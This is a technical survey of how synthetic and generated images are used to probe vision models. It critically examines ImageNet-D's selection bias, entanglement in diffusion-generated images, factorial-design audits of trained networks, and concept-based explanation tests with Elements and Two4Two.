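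The final set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. Most vary the background largely because the researchers tried many more backgrounds than textures or materials. There are about eight pictures per background and 18 per material.

Every model was much less accurate on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet. ResNet-101 fell from 67.7% to 12.6%, and the attention-based ViT-L/16 fell from 68.7% to 9.3%. A smaller CLIP that was not used in the selection fell from 68.0% to 21.9%. Among early vision-language models, LLaVA fell from 79.3% to 49.7% and MiniGPT-4 from 88.8% to 72.0%.

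The vision-language models' scores are not comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues gave these models only two options, the correct object and the wrong one that CLIP had rated most likely. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance.

### Why the drops do not measure how often models fail

ImageNet-D contains only pictures that the surrogate models got wrong, so those models would score zero on it. Selection alone would lower the large CLIP's score from about 95% on all the generated pictures to 0% on the selected ones. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the same point about language tests. Even a careful person who makes occasional mistakes would score 0% on a test made up only of those mistakes.

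For a model that took no part in the selection, the score is not fixed in advance, but it still describes only the selected pictures. Suppose these are a share $s$ of all the pictures generated. The model's overall failure rate is

$$f = s\,f_{\text{selected}} + (1-s)\,f_{\text{rest}}.$$

ImageNet-D measures only $f_{\text{selected}}$, the failure rate on the selected pictures. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogate models had classified correctly. If these came from the same pool as the ImageNet-D pictures, the selected share $s$ is at most about 4%. The smaller CLIP failed on 78% of the selected pictures, which adds only about 3 points to its overall failure rate if $s=0.04$. Based on this score alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3% to 99%, because ImageNet-D leaves out the other 96% of the pictures.

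The drop from ImageNet also doesn't show that unusual backgrounds, textures and materials are the cause. Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs and got even lower scores:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
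| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

They interpret this as evidence that generated pictures reveal failures shared by different models about as well as photographs do. That is a fair conclusion, but the table also shows that selection alone can produce a drop of this size. Some of the selected photographs may be mislabeled, since all four surrogates are likely to misclassify a photograph whose label is wrong.

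As with 3DB's random search, a random sample of the generated pictures would give an estimate of how often models fail, as long as people check the sample before running any model on it. Statistical weighting can sometimes correct for a change in which examples a test contains. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses it to get an unbiased error estimate from deliberately altered test images. Weighting cannot correct ImageNet-D's scores, because pictures that a surrogate model classified correctly had no chance of inclusion, and reweighting the remaining pictures cannot make up for their absence.

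The choice of surrogates also affects comparisons between models, because it determines which pictures remain. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that on two of four language datasets, filtering with a stronger model left fewer examples. In ImageNet-D, three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP, which should lower the scores of other versions. The other CLIP models still scored about 22%, well above the ordinary classifiers' 7–14%, so the selection may have made CLIP's advantage look smaller than it is.

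The easy generated pictures were useful for training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on ImageNet plus the 111,098 pictures, its accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. Adding the same number of ImageNet photographs instead raised it to 24.8%. With the generated pictures, accuracy on ImageNet-D rose much more, from 8.6% to 27.9%, so most of the improvement on generated pictures did not carry over to photographs.

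### Pictures that don't match the prompt

If the generator draws the wrong object, the label is wrong and a correct answer counts as an error. Keeping only the pictures that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 generated pictures lack the requested object, and that every model gets these wrong along with 300 correctly labeled but hard pictures. The faulty pictures are 1% of the whole set but 25% of the selected one. ImageNet-D selects its pictures this way, so it depends on human checks much more than an unselected set would.

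Those checks covered only the object. A picture of a backpack with no wheat field could pass as "a backpack in the wheat field", and Spawrious's search for "dog" doesn't check the location either. Researchers who use a diffusion model to make test images have to check these other factors as well as the label.

Researchers can partly automate the checking by asking a vision-language model questions about each picture. *TIFA* (2023) provides 25,000 questions about the contents of 4,000 prompts. It found that image generators of the time drew common objects and colours well but had trouble with several objects at once and with spatial relations. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has two different models answer the same small questions about each picture. It also uses four yes/no questions to detect unrequested visual styles, which a checklist of requested items would miss.

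These checkers make mistakes too. *DynEval* (2026) criticises GenEval, a widely used test of how well pictures match their prompts, for depending on an object detector, and another evaluator for handling negation and counting poorly. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong, or 83.7%, to be correct. The audit included no pictures that GenEval had accepted, so it doesn't show how many faulty ones GenEval accepts.

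Image generators can also draw things that a prompt mentions but doesn't ask for. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, tested eight generators on 698 prompts containing such mentions. For "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one generator put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Such errors appeared in 41–73% of pictures, depending on the generator. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a picture fits its text, tended to be higher for pictures with these errors.

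Huang and colleagues note that these overall rates come from a selected set of prompts, most of which they kept only if Gemini made the error in at least one of three pictures. The prompts that say something is absent came from templates and weren't selected this way, so their results are a better guide to how often generators fail. On these, the three commercial generators drew the unwanted thing in at most 12% of pictures, and the five open ones in 34–64%. An experimenter who wants a picture without a distractor therefore can't rely on writing "without" in the prompt, especially with an open model. Huang and colleagues also measured how often the thing would have appeared anyway, by replacing the unwanted word with a blank.

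*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer generators need very detailed prompts to produce useful training data, so a newer generator isn't necessarily a better simulator.

### Changing one word changes other things

Even a picture that contains everything in the prompt may differ from its counterpart in unintended ways, because diffusion models learn from photographs, which have their own confounds. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces a background of water, and "a polar bear" a background of snow. Subject and background are *entangled*, meaning that changing one tends to change the other. The same associations make unusual combinations hard to generate. When the prompt described a woman writing with a dart, the model failed to replace the pen with a dart.

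Entanglement is a particular problem for tests like Spawrious, which need dogs in unusual places. If "snow" also gives a dachshund a thicker coat or a different pose, lower accuracy on dachshunds in snow mixes the effect of the background with that of the dog's appearance. Two prompts that differ by one word therefore don't guarantee a counterfactual pair. Part of the problem seems to arise as the model turns text into a picture. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) trained small models to read off an object's attributes at different stages of this process, and generally found the attributes more entangled in the image representation than in the text representation.

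Some researchers try to keep the other factors fixed during generation. *SUB* (2025) describes a test set of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An ordinary prompt for such a bird often gives a typical blue jay. *SUB*'s method generates two pictures together, one of the bird and one that guides the new attribute, and ties their noise predictions in the parts of the image where they are similar. This is meant to change the crown without changing the bird's other attributes.

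Other methods give the generator controls that are closer to a renderer's numerical settings. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found prompts alone inadequate for changing one attribute of faces and brain scans, partly because existing models left out attributes that vary continuously, such as brain volume. Its method adds a diagram of which attributes affect which others and a training penalty for entangling them. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) aims to adjust many attributes by degrees with a single added module, without altering a person's identity. These controls still need checking, and factorial experiments are a statistical way to detect any remaining entanglement.

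Researchers can also make the pairs after generation. Spawrious doesn't supply its dogs and backgrounds as separate layers, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cuts each dog out with segmentation software and places it on a background chosen independently of the breed. The dog keeps its original pixels, position, size and pose. A second check tests for traces of the dog that was originally in the new background. Recombining the images this way restores the control that the prompt lacked but makes them somewhat less realistic, because a dog cut from a sunset scene keeps its sunset lighting when placed in snow.

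## Factorial experiments on a trained vision model

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, uses a simulator with exact settings, such as a renderer, to run experiments on a trained network. The preprint's methods come from the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which combinations of settings to test. A researcher first uses the simulator to measure how much each factor affects the network's errors, then generates training images to correct the faults.

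### Varying several factors at once

A *full factorial design* includes every combination of the factors' chosen settings, or *levels*. Three factors with two levels each require $2^3=8$ runs, one per combination. Each run provides information about all three factors, since the researcher can compare the four runs at one level of any factor with the four at the other. Changing one factor at a time, with two runs at a starting point and two for each change, would also take eight runs, but each comparison would use only four of them.

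A factorial design can also reveal interactions, such as the one between zoom and background in 3DB. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, give an example from a factory where filtration was taking too long. The engineers varied several factors, including the water supply and how fast they added caustic soda. These were the average filtration times in minutes:

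| | Reservoir water | Well water |
|---|---|---|
| Fast addition | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| Slow addition | 65.4 | 42.6 |

Adding the soda slowly saved 3.1 minutes with reservoir water and 35.4 minutes with well water. The *main effect* of slow addition is the average of the two, about 19 minutes. The interaction is half the difference between them, about 16 minutes. The factory had been using reservoir water and adding the soda quickly. Changing one factor at a time from there would have suggested that well water made things worse and slow addition hardly helped, although the two together solved the problem.

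### The F ratio

To decide whether a factor matters, Sarkar uses *analysis of variance*, which compares the differences between groups with the differences inside them. The measurement is the network's *loss* on each image, a number that training tries to reduce and that is higher for worse answers. For $N$ images sorted into $G$ groups by the level of one factor, the F ratio is

$$F=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{\ell}_g-\bar{\ell})^2/(G-1)}{\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(\ell_i-\bar{\ell}_g)^2/(N-G)},$$

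where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, $\bar{\ell}_g$ is the group's average loss and $\bar{\ell}$ is the overall average.

Suppose three images with plain backgrounds have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and three with busy backgrounds have losses of 4, 5 and 6. The group averages are 2 and 5, and the overall average is 3.5. The numerator is $(3(1.5)^2+3(1.5)^2)/1=13.5$ and the denominator is $(2+2)/4=1$, so F is 13.5. If the background had no effect, we would expect an F of about 1.

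Testing five factors makes it more likely that at least one will have a large F by chance. Sarkar therefore uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For the most significant factor, the probability of an F that large arising by chance must be below 0.01, and the threshold rises step by step to the usual 0.05 for the least significant.

Sarkar distinguishes two kinds of fault. A factor has a coverage gap if the network does worse on levels that were rare or absent in training. Sarkar classes a factor as a shortcut if it should be irrelevant and has no coverage gap, but its F statistic is still significant.

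### Two planted faults in dSprites

The first experiment uses *dSprites*, a set of images that forms a full factorial design. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart in one of six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) created the set to test whether networks trained without labels can separate these factors.

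Sarkar trained a small convolutional network to name the shape in an image, using 30,000 training images with two deliberate flaws. Squares appeared only in the first 11 horizontal positions, ellipses in the next 11 and hearts in the last 10, so position alone was enough to identify the shape. The images also included only five of the 40 orientations. The network classified every training image correctly but only 49.9% of a balanced test set, where guessing would score 33%.

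The audit used 5,000 other balanced images. The third column of the table estimates the share of the total variation in loss associated with each factor, calculated from F and the number of levels as $(G-1)F/[(G-1)F+N-G]$.

| Factor | F before correction | Share of variation before correction | F after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | 8% | 8.3 |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 27% | 20.3 |
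| Size | 5.8 | 0.6% | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 0.9% | 1.5 |

A factor's F depends on its number of levels as well as on how much variation it accounts for, so F does not measure importance. Shape has almost five times the F of orientation but accounts for less than a third as much variation.

The audit clearly detected the missing orientations. The evidence for the position shortcut is much weaker, since 32 groups would account for about 0.6% of the variation by chance. Vertical position, which Sarkar had not linked to shape, had nearly as high an F value, and both it and size were significant. Under Sarkar's rule, both would therefore count as shortcuts unless they had coverage gaps, but the results table labels neither.

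To correct the planted faults, Sarkar generated 2,000 images with varied orientations and 500 counterfactual pairs, each with two images that differ only in horizontal position. Further training on these 3,000 images raised accuracy to 79.0%. Adding a penalty for representing the two images of a pair differently lowered accuracy to 75.1%. Training instead on 3,000 images sampled uniformly from dSprites gave 82.4% in one version and 85.1% in another.

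Sarkar treats the uniform samples as an ideal reference because they come from the same balanced distribution as the test. But anyone who can run the audit can also sample the simulator uniformly, without diagnosing anything. Targeted images might be more useful when each image takes a lot of resources to produce or there are too many factors for a uniform sample to cover well. This experiment doesn't test either situation.

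The ranking is in some doubt because the preprint and Sarkar's project page support opposite conclusions about whether targeting helps. Both give 79.0% for targeted data, but the project page gives only 53.8% and 53.5% for the two uniform samples. The preprint's figures are the better guide because it describes the test more fully.

### A shortcut with no main effect

A simple example shows why the audit barely detected the position shortcut. Suppose a network answers "square" for every shape on the left and "heart" for every shape on the right. We test it on equal numbers of squares and hearts on each side and count each mistake as a loss of 1.

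| | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heart | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Position determines every answer the network gives, but it has no main effect on the loss, and its F is exactly zero, because the network is right half the time on each side. The effect is entirely in the interaction, because moving a shape from left to right raises the loss by 1 for squares and lowers it by 1 for hearts.

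The effect is also obvious if we record the network's answer instead of its loss. If we code "square" as 0 and "heart" as 1, the average answer is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Position then has a main effect of 1, the largest possible, and shape has a main effect of 0.

The same thing happens with the three shapes in dSprites. A network that relied only on the planted positions would be right for one shape in three at every position. If it were equally confident everywhere, its average loss would not depend on position. The F of 2.1 may come from some unevenness, such as lower confidence near the borders between the three groups of positions, so it is a poor measure of how much the network relied on position.

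This also weakens Sarkar's conclusion, based on F falling to 1.0, that the correction removed the shortcut. A network that used only position could have the same F. The accuracy of 75.1% after the correction is better evidence, since position alone would give about 33%, but the network could still rely partly on position.

Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis covers only main effects and says that settings with many interactions may need a larger analysis. But a shortcut normally produces an interaction on balanced test images, because the cue helps when it matches the correct answer and hurts when it doesn't. Averaging over the answers can cancel these two effects.

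### Rising sensitivity after the correction

In the second experiment, Sarkar trained a network to label each pixel in simple generated scenes containing three objects. The 500 training scenes varied only in the objects' material. The other five factors stayed fixed, with a plain background, frontal light of normal brightness, a camera at eye level and no object hidden behind another. The audit used 400 scenes in which all six factors varied.

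| Factor | F before correction | F after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Brightness | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Objects hiding one another | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Direction of light | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| Material | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Background complexity clearly mattered most before the correction. Sarkar calls it a shortcut, but every training scene had a plain background, so a high F fits two explanations. The network may have learned that anything not plain is an object, which would be a shortcut, or it may never have learned to cope with a complex background.

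Sarkar then added 100 targeted scenes and 200 counterfactual pairs. The average overlap between the network's regions and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.948 to 0.998. It reached 0.9995 without the penalty on pairs and 1.000 with uniformly sampled scenes, so the test was too easy to separate the methods. (The project page gives the original network 0.332 instead of 0.948.)

The F ratios for camera angle and brightness rose sharply after the correction, as did the one for size in dSprites. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer* and suggests that the penalty frees some of the network's limited capacity, which the network then uses for other irrelevant factors.

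A less worrying explanation is that F rose because the network made fewer errors. F compares a factor's effect with the remaining variation, which is small when errors are few. Based on the F ratios, camera angle accounted for about 1% of the variation in loss before the correction and 40% after it. The shortfall from perfect overlap fell from 0.052 to 0.002, a factor of 26. If the spread of the losses shrank by the same factor, their variance fell by a factor of $26^2=676$, and the part due to camera angle fell by a factor of about 18, despite the much higher F.

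We would need the average loss at each camera angle before and after the correction to tell which explanation is right. Sarkar also gives F ratios only for the network trained with the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty caused the increase. That would require an audit of the network trained on the same images without the penalty.

### Auditing the generator

The third experiment tests whether an audit can detect entanglement in a simulator, a problem that also affects images made from prompts. Sarkar compared two generators of coloured shapes. In the entangled one, the "rough" style enlarged shapes by 30% and the "sketchy" style shrank them by 21%. A medium rough shape was therefore almost as big as a large clean one (15.6 against 16 pixels).

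F for style rose from 2.4 with the perfect generator to 7.1 with the entangled one. F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, which makes sense because the size setting no longer determined the actual size. But F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although the style setting didn't change which shape the generator drew. F can evidently change by about 4 for a factor that is not directly entangled, so the increase of 4.7 for style is not strong evidence by itself.

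The comparison also requires a perfect version of the generator, which does not exist for a diffusion model. With only the entangled generator, a high F for style could mean that the network is sensitive to style or that changing the style also changes something else in the image. Measuring the shapes in the generated images would show the entanglement directly.

### Eight runs for five factors

Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of runs in a full factorial design, so five factors need 32. A *fractional factorial design* uses only some of the combinations, and Sarkar recommends one with eight runs for five factors. The preprint incorrectly describes this design as having resolution IV, which would mean that no main effect is mixed with another main effect or with an interaction between two factors. The error matters for detecting shortcuts.

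We call the factors A to E and code their levels as −1 and +1. The eight runs include every combination of A, B and C. Sarkar sets the other two factors by multiplication, with $D=AB$ and $E=AC$. But the product of A and B is also the column of signs used to calculate their interaction, so we can't separate the main effect of D from the interaction of A and B using the eight results, and the two effects are called *aliases* of each other.

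Because any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written $I$, the two rules imply

$$I=ABD=ACE=BCDE.$$

Multiplying each term by a factor gives that factor's aliases. Leaving out interactions of three or more factors, they are

$$A=BD=CE,\qquad B=AD,\qquad C=AE,\qquad D=AB,\qquad E=AC.$$

Every main effect is aliased with at least one two-factor interaction. Box and Hunter define a design's resolution as the number of letters in the shortest product equal to $I$, which is three here. The design therefore has resolution III, as NIST's *Tabulated Designs* confirms for five factors in eight runs.

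Different rules for D and E would not help. Resolution IV would require two products equal to $I$, each with at least four letters. Any two different products of that length from five letters share at least three. The shared letters cancel when we multiply the two products, which leaves a product of at most two letters that also equals $I$.

The position shortcut, where the network again answers "square" on the left and "heart" on the right, is an example of what can go wrong. Let A to E be shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, in Sarkar's order.

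| Run | Shape | Size | Orientation | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square | Small | Low | Right | High | Wrong |
| 2 | Heart | Small | Low | Left | Low | Wrong |
| 3 | Square | Large | Low | Left | High | Right |
| 4 | Heart | Large | Low | Right | Low | Right |
| 5 | Square | Small | High | Right | Low | Wrong |
| 6 | Heart | Small | High | Left | High | Wrong |
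| 7 | Square | Large | High | Left | Low | Right |
| 8 | Heart | Large | High | Right | High | Right |

In these eight runs, the network gets every small shape wrong and every large one right, although size has no influence on its answers. It gets half the images right for each position of the shape. Size is an alias of the interaction between shape and position, so an audit of these runs would wrongly attribute the errors to size and conclude that position has no effect.

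Something similar happened in Box and Hunter's factory, where engineers first tested seven factors in eight runs. A higher temperature seemed to save 16.6 minutes, but eight more runs with all the settings reversed reduced that estimate to 0.4 minutes. The apparent effect had most likely come from the interaction between water and caustic soda, which the first eight runs could not separate from the effect of temperature. Further trials that changed only the water, to well water, and the addition of caustic soda, to slow, took about 40 minutes each.

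The mistake affects anyone who follows the recommended minimum of eight runs, but not Sarkar's reported results, because those audits used the 5,000 and 400 balanced images. A safe alternative needs only 16 runs, with A to D in every combination and $E=ABCD$. *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* lists all five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions as clear of one another in this design. SAS, a statistical software company, advises using this kind of design, called resolution V, whenever resources allow.

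### What a sound audit would measure

The most direct test for a shortcut is a counterfactual pair, such as the same square on the left and on the right. It helps to record the network's answers, not just whether they differ. If the network labels squares as "hearts" when they are moved to the right, it is following the planted link. A mixture of wrong answers may only mean that it recognizes shapes less well in that part of the image.

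If only the losses are available, the audit should test the interaction between each irrelevant factor and the correct answer. Sarkar's 5,000 dSprites images are enough for this, because sorting them by the three shapes and the three planted groups of positions gives nine cells with about 550 images each. If the network relies on position, loss should be low in the three cells that match the training data and high in the other six.

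The results should also include effects in ordinary units, such as points of accuracy or average loss, so we can compare them before and after a correction. Repeating the training with different starting weights would show whether a pattern comes from the training data or is specific to one network.

### Empty cells in fixed datasets

These tests need enough images in every relevant cell. Boreiko (2023) notes in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* that real-world data probably won't cover all the relevant rare subgroups. If two unusual properties each occur independently in one photograph in 20, both occur in one in 400. Finding 50 photographs with both would then require a dataset of about 20,000, and adding a third such property would raise that to about 400,000.

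Unequal cells can also make an irrelevant factor seem important. Suppose a network ignores the background and recognises 90% of cows and 80% of camels. If 95% of the animals on grass are cows and 95% of those on sand are camels, it will be right on 89.5% of the grass photographs and 80.5% of the sand ones. Sorting by background alone would suggest that the background has a 9-point effect, when it has none. Comparing cows only with cows would remove the error, but that comparison depends on the few photographs of cows on sand.

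When a confound has no exceptions, even this comparison is impossible. Sarkar's biased training images cover only three of the nine combinations of shape and position, and adding more images of the same kind would not cover the other six.

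## Elements and Two4Two, planted cues for testing explanations

Sarkar's audits change the image and record how well the network does. Explanation methods are meant to show more directly what a network uses, for example by highlighting the pixels that mattered most for an answer or reporting whether stripes make the answer "tiger" more likely. They are hard to check. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, either the network relies on snow or the heatmap is wrong, and nobody can tell which without already knowing what the network uses.

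Researchers sometimes know which cue a classifier relies on in real photographs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a test of whether explanations help people discover that a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow or grass around them. With a simulator, researchers can plant such a cue and choose its strength. Elements does this to test methods for finding concepts inside a network, and Two4Two does it for studies of whether explanations help people.

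### Images with a class for every combination

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues built Elements to test a method that describes a network in terms of concepts such as "red" or "striped". Each image contains four simple objects. The user can set an object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, position and texture shift, which moves the pattern slightly so that spots don't always fall in the same place. Elements makes an image in 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR.

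The classes are combinations of colour, shape and texture, such as "striped squares" or "spotted blue triangles". The simpler version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which give 33 combinations of two properties and 36 of three, for a total of 69 classes. An image belongs to a class if at least one of its objects fits the description, so to recognise striped triangles, a network has to detect stripes and a triangular shape on the same object. On the standard version, which has more colours and shapes, a small convolutional network was right 99.98% of the time on new images.

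Researchers configure Elements twice, once for the training set and once for a separate *probe set*. The training set determines what the network can learn, including which concepts occur together. The explanation method uses the images in the probe set as examples of a concept.

### From example images to a TCAV score

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. We can write $g_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the calculation, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. To find "striped" in layer $l$, a researcher runs striped images and random images through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier answers "striped" for activations $a$ when

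$$a\cdot v+b>0.$$

The vector $v$ is the *concept activation vector* (CAV). It points from the random images' side of the boundary towards the striped side.

The next step is to find out whether moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the score for a class. The rate of change for image $x$ is

$$S(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(g_l(x))\cdot v,$$

where the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. TCAV, which stands for testing with CAVs, then takes all images $X_k$ of the class and calculates the share for which this rate is positive:

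$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for stripes is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the gradient for one photograph of a tiger is $(1, -0.5)$. Then $S=0.6-0.4=0.2$, which is positive. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 tiger photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of $S$, so a concept with a very small positive influence in most images can still score high.

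The CAV also depends on which random images the researcher uses, so Nicolson and colleagues computed 30 CAVs for each concept, with different random images each time. They compared the resulting TCAV scores with the scores of vectors made entirely from random images, which are usually close to 0.5. A concept counts as having an influence only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random vectors.

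### Different layers, different answers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, which matters if the CAVs for stripes in two layers don't mean the same thing. Let $f$ be the calculation that leads from an earlier layer to a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ consistent if adding them has the same effect for every possible set of activations:

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2.$$

They prove that a smooth $f$ can satisfy this only if it is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period $v_1$. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to have this form. Many contain ReLU units, for instance, which replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the unit's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases.

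This condition is stricter than TCAV needs, because TCAV only uses the sign of the effect of very small changes. The proof therefore doesn't show that TCAV scores will conflict, but they did in the experiments. In the network trained on Elements, crosses seemed to make "solid red squares" more likely when TCAV was applied to the fourth layer and less likely when it was applied to the fifth. A linear classifier could recognise shapes from either layer more than 93% of the time. A cross is never a square, so the positive score is misleading if the network has learned the rule behind the labels.

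To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues used a consistency score that is 1 when a concept's TCAV scores across layers are all on the same side of the random level and 0 when they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The consistency score averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It was 0.5 or lower for 23% of concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet. The ImageNet figure covers only 96 pairs that the researchers selected, so it may not be typical.

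In one of the ImageNet conflicts, results from a late layer suggested that stripes count in favour of both "tiger" and "leopard", while results from earlier layers suggested that stripes had no influence. Leopards have spots, but this network may still associate them with stripes. For a photograph classifier, there is no known rule we could use to check which result is right.

### When only triangles are red

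The researchers then changed which concepts went together in training. In one version of Elements, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In another, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue. In the most extreme version, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles.

They compared the CAVs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the link between the two concepts became stronger. When the concepts always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. A CAV labelled "red" can therefore also represent "triangle", which is another form of entanglement.

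When colour and shape were unrelated, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

Perfect accuracy doesn't rule that out, however. The network can't have required red, because some striped triangles were green or blue. But every red object in this version was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. The high score for "red" would then be correct. Testing the network on a counterfactual pair, the same striped square in red and in blue, could help to decide. If its score for "striped triangle" is higher for the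 red square, it has probably learned to use colour.

CAVs for different colours also tended to point in partly opposite directions, so "red" partly means "not green and not blue". This effect was weaker with six colours than with three, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that concepts in photographs will form such neat groups. On ImageNet, the closest pairings mostly made sense, such as "field" with "grass" and "earth". "Sidewalk" was close to "hedge", but many of the hedges in the probe set stood beside a path or road. Entanglement can thus come from the example images as well as from the network.

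### Stripes on the left

In a convolutional network, activations roughly preserve the layout of the image. If the probe set has stripes only in the left half, the largest values in the CAV are also on the left, and the vector represents "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. This is a problem if it goes unnoticed, but researchers can also use it to test whether a network is sensitive to position.

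Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for their counterparts on the right often did not differ from the random level. Here TCAV detected a difference that the network must have learned in order to classify the images correctly.

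The researchers could not move the stripes in an ImageNet photograph, so they greyed out either its middle or its edges. The CAVs again depended on which part remained visible. For some classes, the TCAV score was above the random level for one version and below it for the other. Greying out part of a photograph changes more than position, though, because it also hides part of the object and its surroundings.

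### A plausible explanation of a melanoma detector

To see how these problems affect a medical application, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.91. They made CAVs for 12 features that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks, and for three possible confounds (dark corners, dark borders and rulers). Like the metal tokens in chest X-rays, a ruler is not a sign of disease.

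Linear classifiers trained to tell images with a medical feature from random images were only 50–65% accurate, which is not much better than guessing. Replacing the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%. Many of the resulting TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features made a prediction of "melanoma" more likely, as a doctor would expect.

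The similarities between the CAVs suggested that these scores were not trustworthy. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with all the others. These two features have opposite meanings, yet their vectors were the most similar, probably because both used the same images for comparison. The pattern disappeared when the comparison used random images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though many of the scores agreed across layers and matched medical knowledge.

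The linear classifiers recognised the confounds better, with 80–90% accuracy, but the TCAV scores were still inconclusive. There was weak evidence that the network used dark corners. The ruler seemed to make melanoma more likely according to one layer and less likely according to another, though the two layers' CAVs were almost equally accurate. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made this CAV more accurate but hardly changed where it was concentrated.

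All three problems therefore recurred on real images. Elements helps explain how they arise, but it can't show whether this melanoma detector relies on rulers.

### Peaky and Stretchy

A correct explanation may not help its reader, so some researchers test explanations on people. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) argue that photographs are poorly suited to these tests because participants already have ideas about what a computer should look for. In an earlier study, for example, some participants began reasoning about horse-riding equipment.

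Two4Two renders two abstract animals that are new to everyone. Each has a spine of four blocks and two pairs of arms, one at each end of the spine. Stretchy has both pairs turned outwards, while Peaky has one pair moved inwards. Users can set the arms' position, the colours of the animal and background, the shape of the blocks, how far the spine bends, and the animal's rotation and place in the image.

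To plant a cue, the user makes one of these settings depend on the animal. In an example from the paper, Peaky's rotation is between −45 and 0 degrees and Stretchy's is between 0 and 45, so rotation alone distinguishes them. A cue can also be only partly reliable, as when Peaky is blue more often than Stretchy.

Schuessler and colleagues also let the arm positions of the two animals overlap slightly, so that the arms alone don't always reveal the class. Suppose 10% of the animals have arms in a position that is equally common for both. A network that uses only the arms would have to guess on these and would be right 95% of the time overall. It could do better by also using the planted cue. (These numbers are invented.)

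The Two4Two study planted two cues, colour and rotation, and recruited 30 people with an academic degree and a basic mathematical education. The participants saw a grid of images in five columns, ordered from those the network most confidently classified as Stretchy to those it most confidently classified as Peaky. They then rated statements about which patterns the network was using.

| Pattern | Does it indicate the class? | Participants who judged it correctly |
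|---|---|---|
| Position of the arms | Yes, by definition | 83% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes, planted | 43% |
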